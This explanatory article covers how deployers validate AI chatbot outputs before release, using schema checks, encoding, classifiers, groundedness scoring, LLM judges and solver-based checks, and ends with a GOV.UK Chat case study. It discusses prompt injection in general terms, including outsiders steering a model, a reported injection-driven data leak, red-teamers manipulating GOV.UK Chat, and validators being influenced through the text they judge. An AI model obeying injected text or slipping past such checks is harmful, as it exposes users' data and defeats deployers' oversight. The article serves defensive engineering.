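# Using an AI vendor's model to validate the outputs of an AI product feature

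## What is output validation, and when is it a security control?

Output validation means checking software's output against stated rules before it reaches a user or another system. The practice is older than artificial intelligence, but it has become more pressing since companies and public bodies began building product features on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that write a reply to whatever text they receive. Most of these organisations do not train their own models. They buy access from a vendor such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, directly or through a cloud platform, and many pay for a second call to a vendor's model to check the output of the first.

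In an invented example, a household appliance retailer puts a support chatbot on its website. The chatbot is an AI feature, meaning a part of a product whose output is written by a language model. A real AI feature is GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services. The retailer is the deployer because it builds the feature on the vendor's model and is responsible for it to users. When a customer asks whether she can return a kettle, the retailer's code assembles a prompt from standing instructions, passages of the returns policy, her order record and her question. The code sends the prompt to the vendor's model, which in this role is called the generator, and the model returns a draft answer.

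Before the customer sees the draft, the retailer's code runs deterministic checks, in which ordinary software always gives the same verdict on the same text. One such check is whether every link in the answer points to the retailer's own site. The code then sends the draft, with the rules and usually the policy passages, to a validator, a model that checks the output before release. The validator may be a small classifier trained for one kind of content. It may also be a general large language model (LLM) prompted to grade the text, which researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. This can even be the same model as the generator, with different instructions. After the verdict, the retailer's code shows the answer, replaces it with an apology or passes the customer to a member of staff. If no valid verdict arrives, for instance because the vendor's service is down, a system that withholds the answer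 fails closed, and one that shows it anyway fails open.

### Why a model's output counts as untrusted

Programmers have long treated user input as untrusted. A model's output is also untrusted, because the user's text is part of the prompt that shapes it. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software flaws, includes unchecked model output among its ten main risks for applications built on language models. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* likens it to giving users indirect access to functions that the deployer never meant to offer them, and advises treating the model like any other user.

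Besides the customer, anyone who writes text that ends up in the prompt has some influence, including the author of a product review or web page that the feature summarises. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw, traces the problem to the way developers build prompts. *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a section of the catalogue from April 2026, describes the flaw as the model's inability to tell the user's text from the developer's directives.

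Output can also go wrong without an attacker. A model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and MITRE lists a separate weakness for models that developers have configured in a way that produces too many erroneous or unexpected outputs. The validator is exposed to all of these problems, because its verdict is also model output and an outsider may have influenced the draft it reads. The retailer's code should therefore accept only the verdicts it knows, such as "allow" and "block", and treat anything else as no verdict.

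### The older controls

Security standards covered program output long before companies sold access to language models. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2005) included a clause on "output data validation" in their code of practice for information security, now numbered 27002. Under this clause, organisations should check that the processing behind an application's output was correct and "appropriate to the circumstances". The suggested measures include checking that output is plausible, which would catch a household gas bill of £90,000, and reconciling the number of records going in with the number coming out. Half of the measures are organisational: procedures for responding to the results of a check, clear responsibilities, and a log.

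ISO/IEC also noted that developers typically assume a system that has passed its tests will always produce correct output, and that this assumption does not always hold. The remark fits language models better than it fitted the payroll systems of 2005. The clause falls under an objective that covers both errors and misuse, so a deployer can read it as a precedent for catching mistakes as well as attacks.

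The American counterpart focuses more on attackers. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) usually cited as SP 800-53, includes a control called "information output filtering" (SI-15). An organisation that adopts SI-15 names certain programs and validates that their output is "consistent with the expected content". NIST gives the example of SQL injection, in which text that an attacker enters into a form runs as a database command, so a page built to show one customer's record may show thousands. The filter should detect the extraneous content, prevent it from being displayed and alert monitoring tools.

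Almost all of this carries over to a chatbot, but the "expected content" is harder to specify. For a page that displays one order, a programmer can specify it exactly, as one order number, one date and one price. A question about a kettle has too many acceptable answers to list. The rule has to concern meaning, for example that the answer must not promise anything beyond the returns policy. Applying such a rule takes judgement, which deployers use a validator to supply.

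NIST is still working out how its catalogue applies to AI. In a draft outline, NIST (2026) proposed SI-15 for an "overlay" covering predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures or screens job applications. An overlay is a selection of controls tailored to one kind of system. As of October 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still lists the overlay for assistants built on language models as a proposed use case.

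### CWE-1426

In July 2024 MITRE added *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", to its Common Weakness Enumeration. The entry applies to a product that uses a generative AI component "whose behaviors and outputs cannot be directly controlled" and does not sufficiently check that the outputs fit the intended "security, content, or privacy policy". The deployer's own policy is the standard, so a deployer without a written policy has nothing to validate against. The definition does not mention truth, and a false answer falls under it only if the policy forbids false answers.

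MITRE lists four mitigations. One is to let the generative component operate only in an untrusted or non-privileged space, which limits the damage from a bad output even if no one recognises it as bad. Two others apply while the product is running. "Semantic comparators" detect when two differently worded texts mean nearly the same thing, and external components, which MITRE says people call supervisors or guardrails, monitor and moderate the output. The validator in the retailer's chatbot belongs to this group. The fourth is to train the model on good and bad examples, which a deployer who buys a finished model mostly has to leave to the vendor.

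MITRE also warns in the entry that developers may rely heavily on input filtering (screening what the user sends) and model alignment (training a model so that it tends to behave as its vendor intends) because they believe these work better than they do. MITRE gives no measurements to support the warning, but the one real vulnerability it cites is consistent with it. A chat interface for OpenAI's ChatGPT validated the model's input but did not properly validate its output, which allowed cross-site scripting, an attack that makes a visitor's browser run code the site's owner never put there. A deployer can overrate a validator in the same way, because the validator is also a model whose good behaviour depends on its training.

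However, MITRE discourages analysts from using CWE-1426 to classify real vulnerabilities, because people frequently misinterpret the entry and it may change a lot. The working group that wrote it chose to publish quickly and add to it later. MITRE asks analysts to look first for a more familiar root cause. If a product feeds model output straight into a component that executes code, the flaw is code injection. If the product should have encoded the output and did not, an older entry on encoding applies. Most cases of prompt injection belong under command injection.

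The record so far suggests the caution is justified. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists only three vulnerabilities filed under the number, all from 2025. Microsoft filed one, a way to bypass a security feature in its code editor and the GitHub Copilot assistant. Mattermost, which makes workplace chat software, filed the other two. In one, the company had not restricted which web domains a model could contact, so a prompt injection could send data out. The other let users find out when colleagues had read a channel, because the software did not enforce access permissions on an AI plugin, and the description does not make clear how unchecked model output was involved. MITRE itself says in its 2026 section on AI products that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. According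 to the change history that GCVE reproduces, MITRE has since changed how the entry relates to others, but not its definition or "discouraged" label.

CWE-1426 provides a useful definition, but three filings are too few to estimate how often deployers skip output validation.

### Three kinds of failure

When people complain of a bad output, they may mean that it harmed another system, broke a policy or was false. A check designed for one of these problems will often miss the others. Invented examples involving the retailer's chatbot can illustrate all three.

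Suppose a customer gets the chatbot to include a fragment of script in its answer, and the browser of the employee who later opens the transcript runs it. The output has harmed another system. OWASP's LLM05 concerns exactly this: insufficient validation and handling of model output before it passes downstream to a browser, a database or a file system. The standard remedy is to encode the output, which means converting certain characters so that the browser displays the text and does not execute it. The encoding software need not understand a word of the answer. Of the seven measures OWASP recommends under LLM05, none calls for a second model. (OWASP's separate verification standard for AI systems, AISVS, has its own requirements on output.)

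Suppose the search for the customer's order also brings up a neighbour's record, and the chatbot includes the neighbour's address in its reply. The reply breaks the privacy policy because of who is reading it, even though the address is accurate and, as plain text, harms no program. Pattern-matching code may well find the address, but a person or program still has to determine whether this customer may see it. OWASP classifies such cases separately, as sensitive information disclosure.

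In the last case, the chatbot tells the customer that she has sixty days to return the kettle, when the policy gives her thirty. Encoding would not change the sentence, and a filter for personal data would find nothing. OWASP also lists this problem separately from LLM05, under misinformation. Deployers can often check groundedness, which means whether the source documents given to the generator support the output. A grounded output can still be false. If the retailer cut the period to fourteen days last week and its search still returns the old page, "thirty days" is grounded but false. The neighbour's address would also pass a groundedness check, because the order record supports it.

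A deployer can change which categories a failure falls into by writing rules. Once the retailer's content policy forbids the chatbot from stating any return period that isn't on the policy page, the false sixty-day answer also breaks policy, and the definition of CWE-1426 covers it. Prompt injection can cause any of these failures, so it isn't a fourth category.

### When a check is a security control

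The retailer could use the same model, with nearly the same prompt, as either a quality measure or a security control. To measure quality, the validator could score a sample of the day's conversations every night for clarity and accuracy, and the product team could read the averages on Monday. As a security control, it would check each answer before it reaches the customer, and the system would block any that contained personal data about anyone except the signed-in customer. The system would also record every verdict, and a named security manager would have to follow up the blocked answers.

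Output validation is a security control only when it has all five of these: a named threat, a defined rule, enforcement before release, a log and an owner. Neither NIST nor ISO/IEC sets out the five as a single test, but all of them come from the older controls. NIST ties SI-15 to a type of attack, to expected content and to preventing the offending material from being displayed; ISO/IEC asked for the log and the assigned responsibilities. A filter for rude answers, for example, has a rule and enforces it, but usually addresses no threat. A validator that only sends its verdicts to a dashboard keeps a log, but doesn't stop bad answers from reaching customers.

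An accuracy check can be a quality measure or a security control, depending on what the retailer is worried about. If the worry is that the model will get the return period wrong, the check is mainly a quality measure, although ISO/IEC's concern with errors would allow it to count as a security control. If the worry is that customers will coax the chatbot into promising refunds and then hold the company to them, the same check can serve as a security control because there is a threat.

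Testing a model before launch is different from checking its outputs live. In testing, the deployer runs a collection of prompts through the system and estimates how often it goes wrong. A live check evaluates a single output before the customer sees it. MITRE's entry on prompt injection, which GCVE reproduces, recommends testing each time a developer adopts a new model or someone updates the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), and separately recommends components that monitor the output in operation. The live check is still necessary after a good test result, for the reason ISO/IEC gave in 2005, and testing is still necessary with a live check in place because the validator itself has to be tested.

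A check can have all five features and still be weak. NIST uses the term "strength of mechanism" for qualities such as correctness, completeness and resistance to bypass. For a validator, two rates measure correctness. Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs it catches, and the miss rate is the share it lets through. Specificity is the share of good outputs it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share it rejects. The base rate is the share of the generator's outputs that are bad before any check. Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate together determine the residual rate, which is the share of delivered outputs that are still bad. If the generator and the validator tend to fail on the same cases, their errors are correlated, and the validator will catch fewer of this generator's mistakes than you would expect from its record on other texts.

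Whether people outside the company should believe the figures depends on assurance, which NIST describes as the measure of confidence in the capability that controls provide. In practice, this means third parties can inspect evidence that the control does what its owner claims. The retailer's log would be part of that evidence but not enough on its own, because it would show what the validator blocked but not which bad answers it let through.

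## Which checks can ordinary code make, and which need a model?

Ordinary code can check rules that depend on exact comparisons, such as a maximum length or a list of permitted web domains. The retailer's rule against promising anything beyond the returns policy depends on what the output means, so checking it needs a model.

### Checks in code

Many AI features ask the generator for a structured object that other software can process. The retailer might ask for a reply, the number of the policy passage supporting it, an action ("none" or "refund") and an amount. The object is usually in JSON, a common text format for exchanging data, and a schema lists its fields and the type of value each can hold. Code can reject an object that breaks the schema, and some vendors also enforce the schema while the model is writing. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* bases its guarantee of a valid object on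 constrained decoding, in which the vendor's software lets the model choose only text that keeps the object valid. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the model will not leave out a required field or invent a value outside a fixed list.

A valid object can still hold the wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested how well models extract data from text, images and audio. Nearly all of them could produce valid JSON, but the best score for correct values was 83.0% on text, 67.2% on images and 23.7% on audio. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar gap in agents that turn a customer's request into an order. The strongest model tested, GPT-OSS 120B-fast, satisfied the schema every time but got the meaning right in only 81.3% of cases with schema enforcement and 83.0% without it. With enforcement, the much smaller Gemma-2-2B also satisfied the schema every time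 but got the meaning right in only 2.0% of cases. The gap arises because a schema contains no information about what the customer asked for, which is true whichever model is used. None of the models tested is a 2026 flagship, so the failure rates may not carry over.

Code can also flag answers that are too long or in an unexpected language. *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, recommends both checks because either problem may mean that a user has manipulated the model.

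Encoding protects the program that receives the text, and the right encoding depends on where the text goes. OWASP recommends one kind for web pages and another for database queries. The retailer may put the same answer in a chat window, an email and a staff database, and characters that are harmless in one can act as commands in another.

For databases, OWASP recommends parameterised queries, in which a programmer writes the command in advance and leaves gaps for the values. If the model supplies an order number containing a fragment of a database command, the database treats the fragment as part of the order number and doesn't run it. The order number could still belong to another customer, so the retailer's code should add the signed-in customer's identity rather than take it from the model. Parameters also don't help when the model writes the whole query. In OWASP's example, a user asks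 a chat feature for a query that deletes every table. A database account with no permission to delete would block that query however the model worded it.

Code can compare each link's domain with an allowlist and remove links to domains that aren't on it. Images and other resources that load automatically need stricter treatment, because the browser contacts the outside server as soon as the answer appears, and the request can carry information. The deployer can strip external images from answers. It can also set a Content Security Policy, which limits where the browser may load a page's resources from. OWASP recommends such a policy as a defense against injected scripts. Together, these measures keep the browser from automatically loading anything from an unlisted server. They don't check whether a page on a listed site supports the answer, or whether the site lets strangers publish there.

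Pattern matching finds personal data and secrets that have a regular format, such as email addresses and many of the access keys that programs use to log in to each other. Payment card numbers include a check digit, which lets code rule out most random strings of digits. FINOS considers static filters easy to apply to emails, domains and company names, but not to people's names or private information in general. A filter for a person named Rose Hill would also block directions to a place called Rose Hill. Code can sometimes also check whether the customer is entitled to see the data, for instance by comparing an email address in the answer with the one on her account.

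If the model writes its own citations, it may invent a document. To prevent this, the retailer can have the model give only a passage number. The retailer's code then looks up that number among the passages the search fetched for this question, rejects any number that isn't there, and prints the title and link from the search record. Every citation then leads to a document that the search found. This code can't check whether the document supports the sentence beside it, because that depends on what the two texts mean.

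### Checks that need a model

The crudest check on meaning is a list of forbidden words. A list containing "kill" would block advice to kill the power before descaling a kettle, and it would miss a threat that used none of the listed words. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, describes keyword checks as the simplest guardrails and says more modern ones usually add machine learning to capture a statement's meaning.

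A safety classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories such as violence or sexual content. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells one as part of a service that passes messages between an application and its model vendors. Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes a version that runs Llama Guard 3 8B, a moderation model from Meta, on prompts, responses or both. The deployer selects the hazard categories and chooses whether the service flags or blocks the text. GovTech prefers classifiers that return a score, because a product team can then log a doubtful answer, warn about a worse one and block the worst. It built its own classifier, LionGuard, because one trained on general internet text may misjudge terms that people use in Singapore. All such classifiers miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. They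 also don't address the retailer's main worry, because an answer that offers sixty days to return a kettle doesn't fall into any hazard category.

A typical groundedness check first splits the answer into claims. For example, "You can return the kettle within thirty days and we'll pay the postage" makes two claims. A model then scores each claim against the source, and code combines the scores. Taking the lowest score lets one unsupported claim block the answer, while averaging lets several trivial true claims outweigh a false one.

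Judging smaller pieces seems to catch more errors. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues compared several checks on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, running each pair three times. One groundedness method caught 50.9% of the wrong answers when it judged each response as a whole, and 84.8% when it judged short stretches of text separately. Judging the shorter stretches also raised more false alarms, reducing the share of correct answers the method accepted from 87.6% to 70.6%.

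Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a groundedness check on Bedrock, its platform for renting models. According to *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, from the documentation for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, the service gives each answer separate scores for grounding in the source and relevance to the question. The deployer sets a threshold from 0 to 0.99 for each score, and the service can block an answer that scores below either threshold. In one of AWS's examples, a bank's source document lists 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments, but the answer gives it as the card's transaction charge. A search for the number would find it in the source, but AWS classes the answer as ungrounded.

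AWS suggests 0.7 as a reasonable starting threshold for conversational uses on its "Standard" tier. The older "Classic" tier lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, so a friendly opening line could count against a correct answer. Because the tiers score the same answer differently, AWS tells deployers to test their thresholds on their own data before switching tiers. A deployer could also switch by accident, because updating a Standard guardrail without specifying the tier reverts it to Classic. GovTech notes that the scores of most machine learning models don't correspond to real probabilities until someone calibrates them, so a threshold of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the delivered answers will be right.

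When a rule fits neither a fixed list of hazards nor a comparison with sources, the deployer can write it in ordinary language and use an LLM as a judge. For example, a public health chatbot might have to explain how to pay for treatment without giving medical advice. Staff can change the rule by editing a paragraph, with no retraining. In the comparison by An and colleagues, a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, caught 91.2% of the wrong answers and let through 55.0% of the correct ones. When three judges all had to approve an answer, they caught 94.6% of the wrong answers but let through only 32.4% of the correct ones.

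### Translating the policy into logic

*Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model acting as judge can only be probably right, and that even strong judges approve too many violations to meet a 1% limit. It favors having a model translate the problem into formal logic and ordinary code check the result. AWS offers such a hybrid on Bedrock as Automated Reasoning checks.

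A deployer first uploads a policy document. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the service extracts variables, such as the number of days since purchase, and rules, most of which should have an if-then form. For the retailer, one rule might be that if the customer bought the item more than thirty days ago and it isn't faulty, no refund is due. Staff can review and test the rules before anyone relies on them. When the chatbot drafts an answer, several models independently translate the question and the draft into the same variables. The service compares the translations and, if enough of them agree, passes the result to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

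A "valid" result means the claim follows from the rules, and "invalid" means it contradicts them. The result is "satisfiable" if the claim could be true or false depending on unstated facts. Other results cover contradictory premises and text that the models could not translate reliably.

An and colleagues illustrate the method with a park's admission charges. A senior has $35.40 to spend in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly tells her that it isn't enough. The 40% senior discount reduces the low-season price from $37.50 to $22.50, but a $10 processing fee and tax bring the total to $35.75, which is 35 cents more than she has. She can pay less by using credit, which the park sells at a reduced price. Using it caps her discount at 25%, but $15 of credit costs only $9, so the total with tax falls to about $35.34. The solver found that combination and returned "satisfiable". Claude Sonnet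 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, older models by October 2026, both accepted the chatbot's answer as valid. Solvers are very well suited to problems like this, where several conditions interact.

When AWS released the service in August 2025, its announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the figure. Neither announcement defines accuracy, but the figure probably refers to what An and colleagues, most of whom work for AWS, call soundness, the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. The service wrongly approved ten answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%.

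The service scored 42.4% on accuracy as most people would understand it, the share of verdicts that were right. In 1,131 decisions about correct answers, it approved only 169 (14.9%). A check that rejected every answer would have perfect soundness, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. The fairest figure in the service's favour is the share of wrong answers it stopped, 548 of 558 (98.2%), against 94.6% for the three judges. An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that in a regulated industry a false approval does far more harm than a false rejection, after which the system can revise the answer or pass it to staff. A retailer would have to decide whether its staff could handle that many referrals.

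Two features of the test limit what a deployer can infer from these results. An and colleagues made most of the wrong answers by mechanically editing correct ones, for instance by removing a condition, and they say real models may err differently. The test also used extracted rules that nobody had corrected. In a smaller study of Ryanair's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the rules, which raised the share of correct answers approved from 25.0% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none. But that study included only 18 decisions about wrong answers, and a check that approved one in ten wrong answers would still have about a 15% chance of making no errors in 18 decisions.

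The solver's logic is reliable, so most of the risk is in translation, which happens twice. The first translation turns the policy document into rules. Ryanair's policy says early on that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and only later lists exceptions. The service turned the early sentence into a rule without exceptions, which contradicted another rule granting a refund to passengers denied boarding. The document was also ambiguous about whether a passenger who travels after a five-hour delay can still claim, and only someone at the airline could say which reading was right.

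The second translation is from the conversation to the variables. AWS warns that if a variable's description is vague, the models may fail to convert "2 years" of service into 24 months. Agreement between several models reduces such errors, but all of them may misread a sentence in the same way. Some content may also have no matching variable. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says he can submit homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service may return "valid". *VeriCoT* (2025), which describes a similar research system, acknowledges that the system can prove that the translated reasoning follows from its premises, but cannot guarantee that the original wording or the premises are correct.

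Even a perfect translation into logic would not catch every misleading statement. In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue that a logically sound statement can still mislead, because people infer more than the words entail. If the retailer gives everyone thirty days, "members can return the kettle within thirty days" is true, but most readers would conclude that non-members can't. They propose using a language model to check the output of the logic, because it tends to draw the same inferences as people.

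### A refund nobody is owed

Suppose a customer wants to return a working kettle because she no longer likes the colour. She bought it 47 days ago, and the policy allows returns within 30 days. The chatbot drafts this reply: "I'm sorry the colour wasn't right. You paid £40 for the kettle, and you can have a full refund. It will go back to the card you used within five working days." The object containing the reply cites passage 3, the returns policy, and sets the action to "refund" and the amount to 40.

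The table shows what each check would do if it worked as intended. In the groundedness rows, each supported claim scores 1 and each unsupported claim scores 0.

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Passes | Every field is present and has the right type |
| Encoding and link allowlist | Pass | The reply contains no code, links or images |
| Pattern matching | Passes | The reply contains no card number, address or key |
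| Citation from search records | Passes | The search did fetch passage 3 |
| Safety classifier | Passes | The reply is polite and harmless |
| Groundedness, average score, threshold 0.7 | Passes | The price, the card and the five days are supported, so the average is 0.75 |
| Groundedness, lowest score | Stops it | The source does not support a refund after forty-seven days |
| LLM-as-a-judge with the policy and order record | Stops it | The reply promises more than the policy allows |
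| Automated Reasoning checks | "Invalid" if the text includes the purchase date, otherwise "satisfiable" | Without the date, the refund could be due or not |
| Date rule in the refund software | Stops the payment | Forty-seven is more than thirty |

Every check that stops the reply itself depends on a model at some point, and needs the right facts as well as sound judgement. If the retailer sends the validator the policy but not the order record, the validator cannot detect that the purchase is too old. AWS designed Automated Reasoning checks to report findings without blocking anything, so the retailer's code has to act on the result.

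The date rule, by contrast, ignores the reply and compares two dates in the retailer's own database, so no wording can affect it. However, it stops only the payment, and the customer would still have read a promise that the company doesn't intend to keep. The retailer can prevent most of these promises by deciding on the refund before telling the customer about it. The model proposes a refund, the refund software accepts or refuses it, and code writes the sentence about money from the result. The model still writes the rest of the reply, so the validator still has to check that part for promises.

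### Dividing the work

The refund example suggests that deployers should try to turn questions of meaning into exact ones before paying for a second model. Code applies an exact rule the same way every time, and a model would only add errors. A second model is worth using for the remaining questions, such as whether a passage supports a sentence or whether a friendly reply amounts to a promise.

Neither kind of check should be the only safeguard against a bad output causing a serious loss. OWASP warns that flaws in output handling do more damage when the model has privileges beyond those intended for users. The retailer could limit the chatbot to one refund per order, never above the price paid, and require staff approval for anything over £50. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies formal proof to the same kind of limit, testing whether a reviewed policy allows a model's proposed action, given trusted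 records and what the system has already done. Its guarantee holds only if the formal policy and the records are right. But an action such as a £40 refund on a particular order is already in a structured form, so checking it can avoid much of the translation that makes free text hard to check.

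## How does a vendor's model check an answer before the user sees it?

The retailer's code checks a reply by making a second call to a vendor's model, which acts as the validator. The validator has only the information the code puts in that call's prompt, even if the same model wrote the reply.

### From draft to verdict

After the generator drafts a reply to the customer who dislikes the colour of her kettle, the code runs its deterministic checks first, so that it can reject a draft with a broken schema or a forbidden link without paying for a second model call. It then builds the validator's prompt from standing instructions, a numbered list of rules, the draft, and usually the policy passages and the order record. Rule 4 might forbid any promise of a refund, replacement or discount. The code also marks where the draft begins and ends, so that the validator judges any instructions in it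 without obeying them. This lowers the risk of prompt injection but doesn't remove it.

The validator returns its result in a format that code can read. In GOV.UK Chat, for example, the model returns "False | None" for an acceptable answer, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, developers' notes last updated in April 2026. If the answer breaks rules 3 and 4, the model returns "True" followed by those two numbers, which the code converts into the names of the rules.

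A verdict this short is quick to produce and easy to parse. However, the model lists only the broken rules, so the code can't tell a rule that the answer satisfied from one that the model skipped. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* includes a sample, from a check on users' messages, that gives a status for every check as well as an overall status. A deployer could ask a validator for a status on every rule and reject any verdict that omits one. The code should also reject a verdict that contradicts itself, such as "False" with a rule number attached.

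Once the code has a valid verdict, it uses it to determine what happens to the response. LLPhant's *Guardrails*, the manual for a programming library, lists four options: pass the response on, try again, block it, or hand it to a routine that the deployer has written. That routine could put the conversation in a queue for staff.

Redaction removes the offending words and releases the rest. It works for an email address because code can find exactly where the address starts and stops. Umbraco, which makes software for managing websites, supports redaction only for pattern-based checks. Its model-based checks can't identify positions in the text, so the software treats a redaction rule that uses one of these checks as a warning at run time. A deployer who doesn't know this might think the software is removing text that it is only flagging.

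Redaction also works badly for promises. If the code deleted "you can have a full refund" from a reply, the next sentence might still tell the customer that the money will reach her card in five working days. When a reply breaks the rule on promises, the retailer would do better to have the generator write a new draft, show a fixed apology with a link to the policy, or pass the customer to staff. Passing her to staff makes most sense when the policy is ambiguous, because a new draft would be another guess.

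### What the validator reads

A validator that reads only the draft can miss what the draft means. Suppose the customer asks, "So I'll get my £40 back?" and the chatbot drafts, "Yes, that's right." The draft promises a refund, but that is clear only when it is read with the question. This mistake can be built into the software. In *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, Drupal user abhisekmazumdar reported that two checks in Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, received the whole conversation but examined only the final message.

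Sending the whole conversation, the sources and the order record costs more and takes longer. It also gives outsiders more ways to influence the verdict, because they wrote some of that text. How much to send depends on the rule being checked. The model can check for insults with little beyond the draft, but it also needs the sources to check for unsupported claims.

### When the check fails or takes too long

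The second call can time out, exceed the vendor's usage limits or return something that isn't a valid verdict. According to the *Guardrails Overview*, Drupal's built-in moderation check on users' messages fails closed, meaning it blocks the message if the check can't be completed. Failing closed is also safer for an output check that enforces a security rule, because otherwise anyone who can stop the check from completing can get an unchecked answer.

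If the feature fails closed, a fault in the validator stops the whole feature. The extra downtime may be small if both calls go to the same vendor, because an outage would probably have stopped the generator anyway. A usage limit, however, can block the validator alone, since the first call may use up the last of the allowance and leave the code with a draft it can't check. The retailer can prepare for this with a fixed reply that links to the returns policy, because a fixed reply needs no model and no check.

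Retrying after a rejection can let more bad answers through. Suppose the search has missed the relevant page, so every draft is wrong, and the validator catches 90% of wrong drafts. With one draft, the customer has a 10% chance of receiving a wrong answer. If the code allows two more attempts and the validator's misses are independent, the chance rises to 27%, because each new draft is another opportunity for the validator to miss the error. In practice, the increase would probably be smaller, because a validator that rejects one draft will tend to reject similar ones. But if the code gives the generator the reason for the rejection, the generator may reword the wrong claim without removing it.

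Each retry also makes the customer wait longer. If a draft takes four seconds and a check takes two, a customer whose first two drafts fail waits eighteen seconds to see the third. One retry is a reasonable limit for most support chatbots, with a fixed reply or a handoff to a member of staff if the second draft also fails.

### Why streaming conflicts with checking

Many chatbots stream their answers, so the user sees the first words while the model is still writing the rest. A validator that judges the whole answer can't start until the model has finished. Umbraco's software runs pattern checks during the stream and model-based checks after it ends, when the user may have already read the whole answer.

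The deployer could hold the text back until the check is finished, but that loses the speed advantage of streaming. It could instead check each sentence before showing it, but this requires more calls, and the next sentence can change the meaning of the one before. "You can return the kettle for a full refund" is false for some customers on its own, but true once the chatbot adds "if you bought it within the last thirty days". A sentence-by-sentence validator would either block the first sentence and lose a good answer, or allow it even though the condition might never follow. The deployer could also stream the answer and withdraw it if the check fails, which may be tolerable if the wording is clumsy but not if the answer reveals a neighbour's address.

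A deployer can make the wait more bearable without streaming the answer. The code can immediately show text that no model wrote, such as a note that the product is searching the returns policy, or links to the pages the search found.

### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service, the part of the British government that runs GOV.UK, built its first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. The prototype used OpenAI's technology and passages retrieved from the site (Government Digital Service, *The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024). In 2024 a red team, a group of people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, tested a later version. They found several problems that the GOV.UK Chat team did not think it could solve by rewording the generator's instructions, so it decided to check the answers as well.

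*Output guardrails*, a Government Digital Service decision record dated 9 July 2024, describes three designs the team considered. The first was a separate call for each rule. This would have shown which rule had failed and allowed a different model for each, but it would have cost more, taken longer and used more of the vendor's allowance. The second was a single call with all the rules in one prompt. This would be cheaper and faster, but the results would be harder to interpret and the prompt's complexity might cause errors. The third was to fine-tune a model (train an existing one further) on a large set of artificial questions and answers. The team expected this to give accurate, tailored results but would have had to repeat the training.

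The team chose to check the answer with a single call to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time, after the generator had written it. Tests had shown "good results for accuracy" at lower cost, although the record contains no figures. The deadline for a live pilot also influenced the decision. The team stopped its early work on fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and acknowledged that this would leave it with no evidence for comparing the two approaches. It also put off the question of whether the order of the rules in the prompt affected the results.

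Checking all the rules in a single call can save a lot of money when the validator has a lot to read. Vendors charge by the token, which is a word fragment. If the answer and its sources total 3,000 tokens, ten separate calls must process 30,000 tokens, plus the rules. Speed is a weaker argument for a single call, because code can make the ten calls at once and wait only for the slowest. With either design, each added rule is another way to reject a good answer. If each of twelve rules wrongly rejected 1% of good answers, independently of the others, the validator would reject about 11% of them.

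The team planned to pay "particular attention" to the false-positive rate, because blocking good answers would make the service less useful. It considered misses "acceptable in a closed pilot", but that reasoning no longer applies because the service is now open to every user of the GOV.UK app.

The team also chose to show users one general message about a blocked answer rather than name the rule the answer had broken. Naming the rule would help an honest user rephrase the question, but it would also help someone probing the system.

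The team strengthened the output check in response to testing before the public pilot began in November 2024. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that people could still manipulate the system into producing harmful output, as had happened in internal tests. Two months later, the team published most of the code but kept the prompts private. Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) reports that the team's tests had shown the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. Outsiders can therefore read how the code handles a verdict, but not the exact rules behind it.

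The team later replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's Claude. In the parliamentary answer *Electronic Government*, the minister Lloyd (2025) listed performance, security, data protection, cost and government standards as the grounds for choosing models. The team uses Claude through AWS's Bedrock platform, and in July 2025 it switched from AWS's programming tools to Anthropic's own. The Government Digital Service's *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025) gives more reliable prompt caching as one reason for the switch. With prompt caching, the vendor stores the unchanging part of a prompt so that it doesn't have to process that part in full on each call. The team was thinking of the generator's prompts, but caching also suits validators well because their rules stay the same from one answer to the next.

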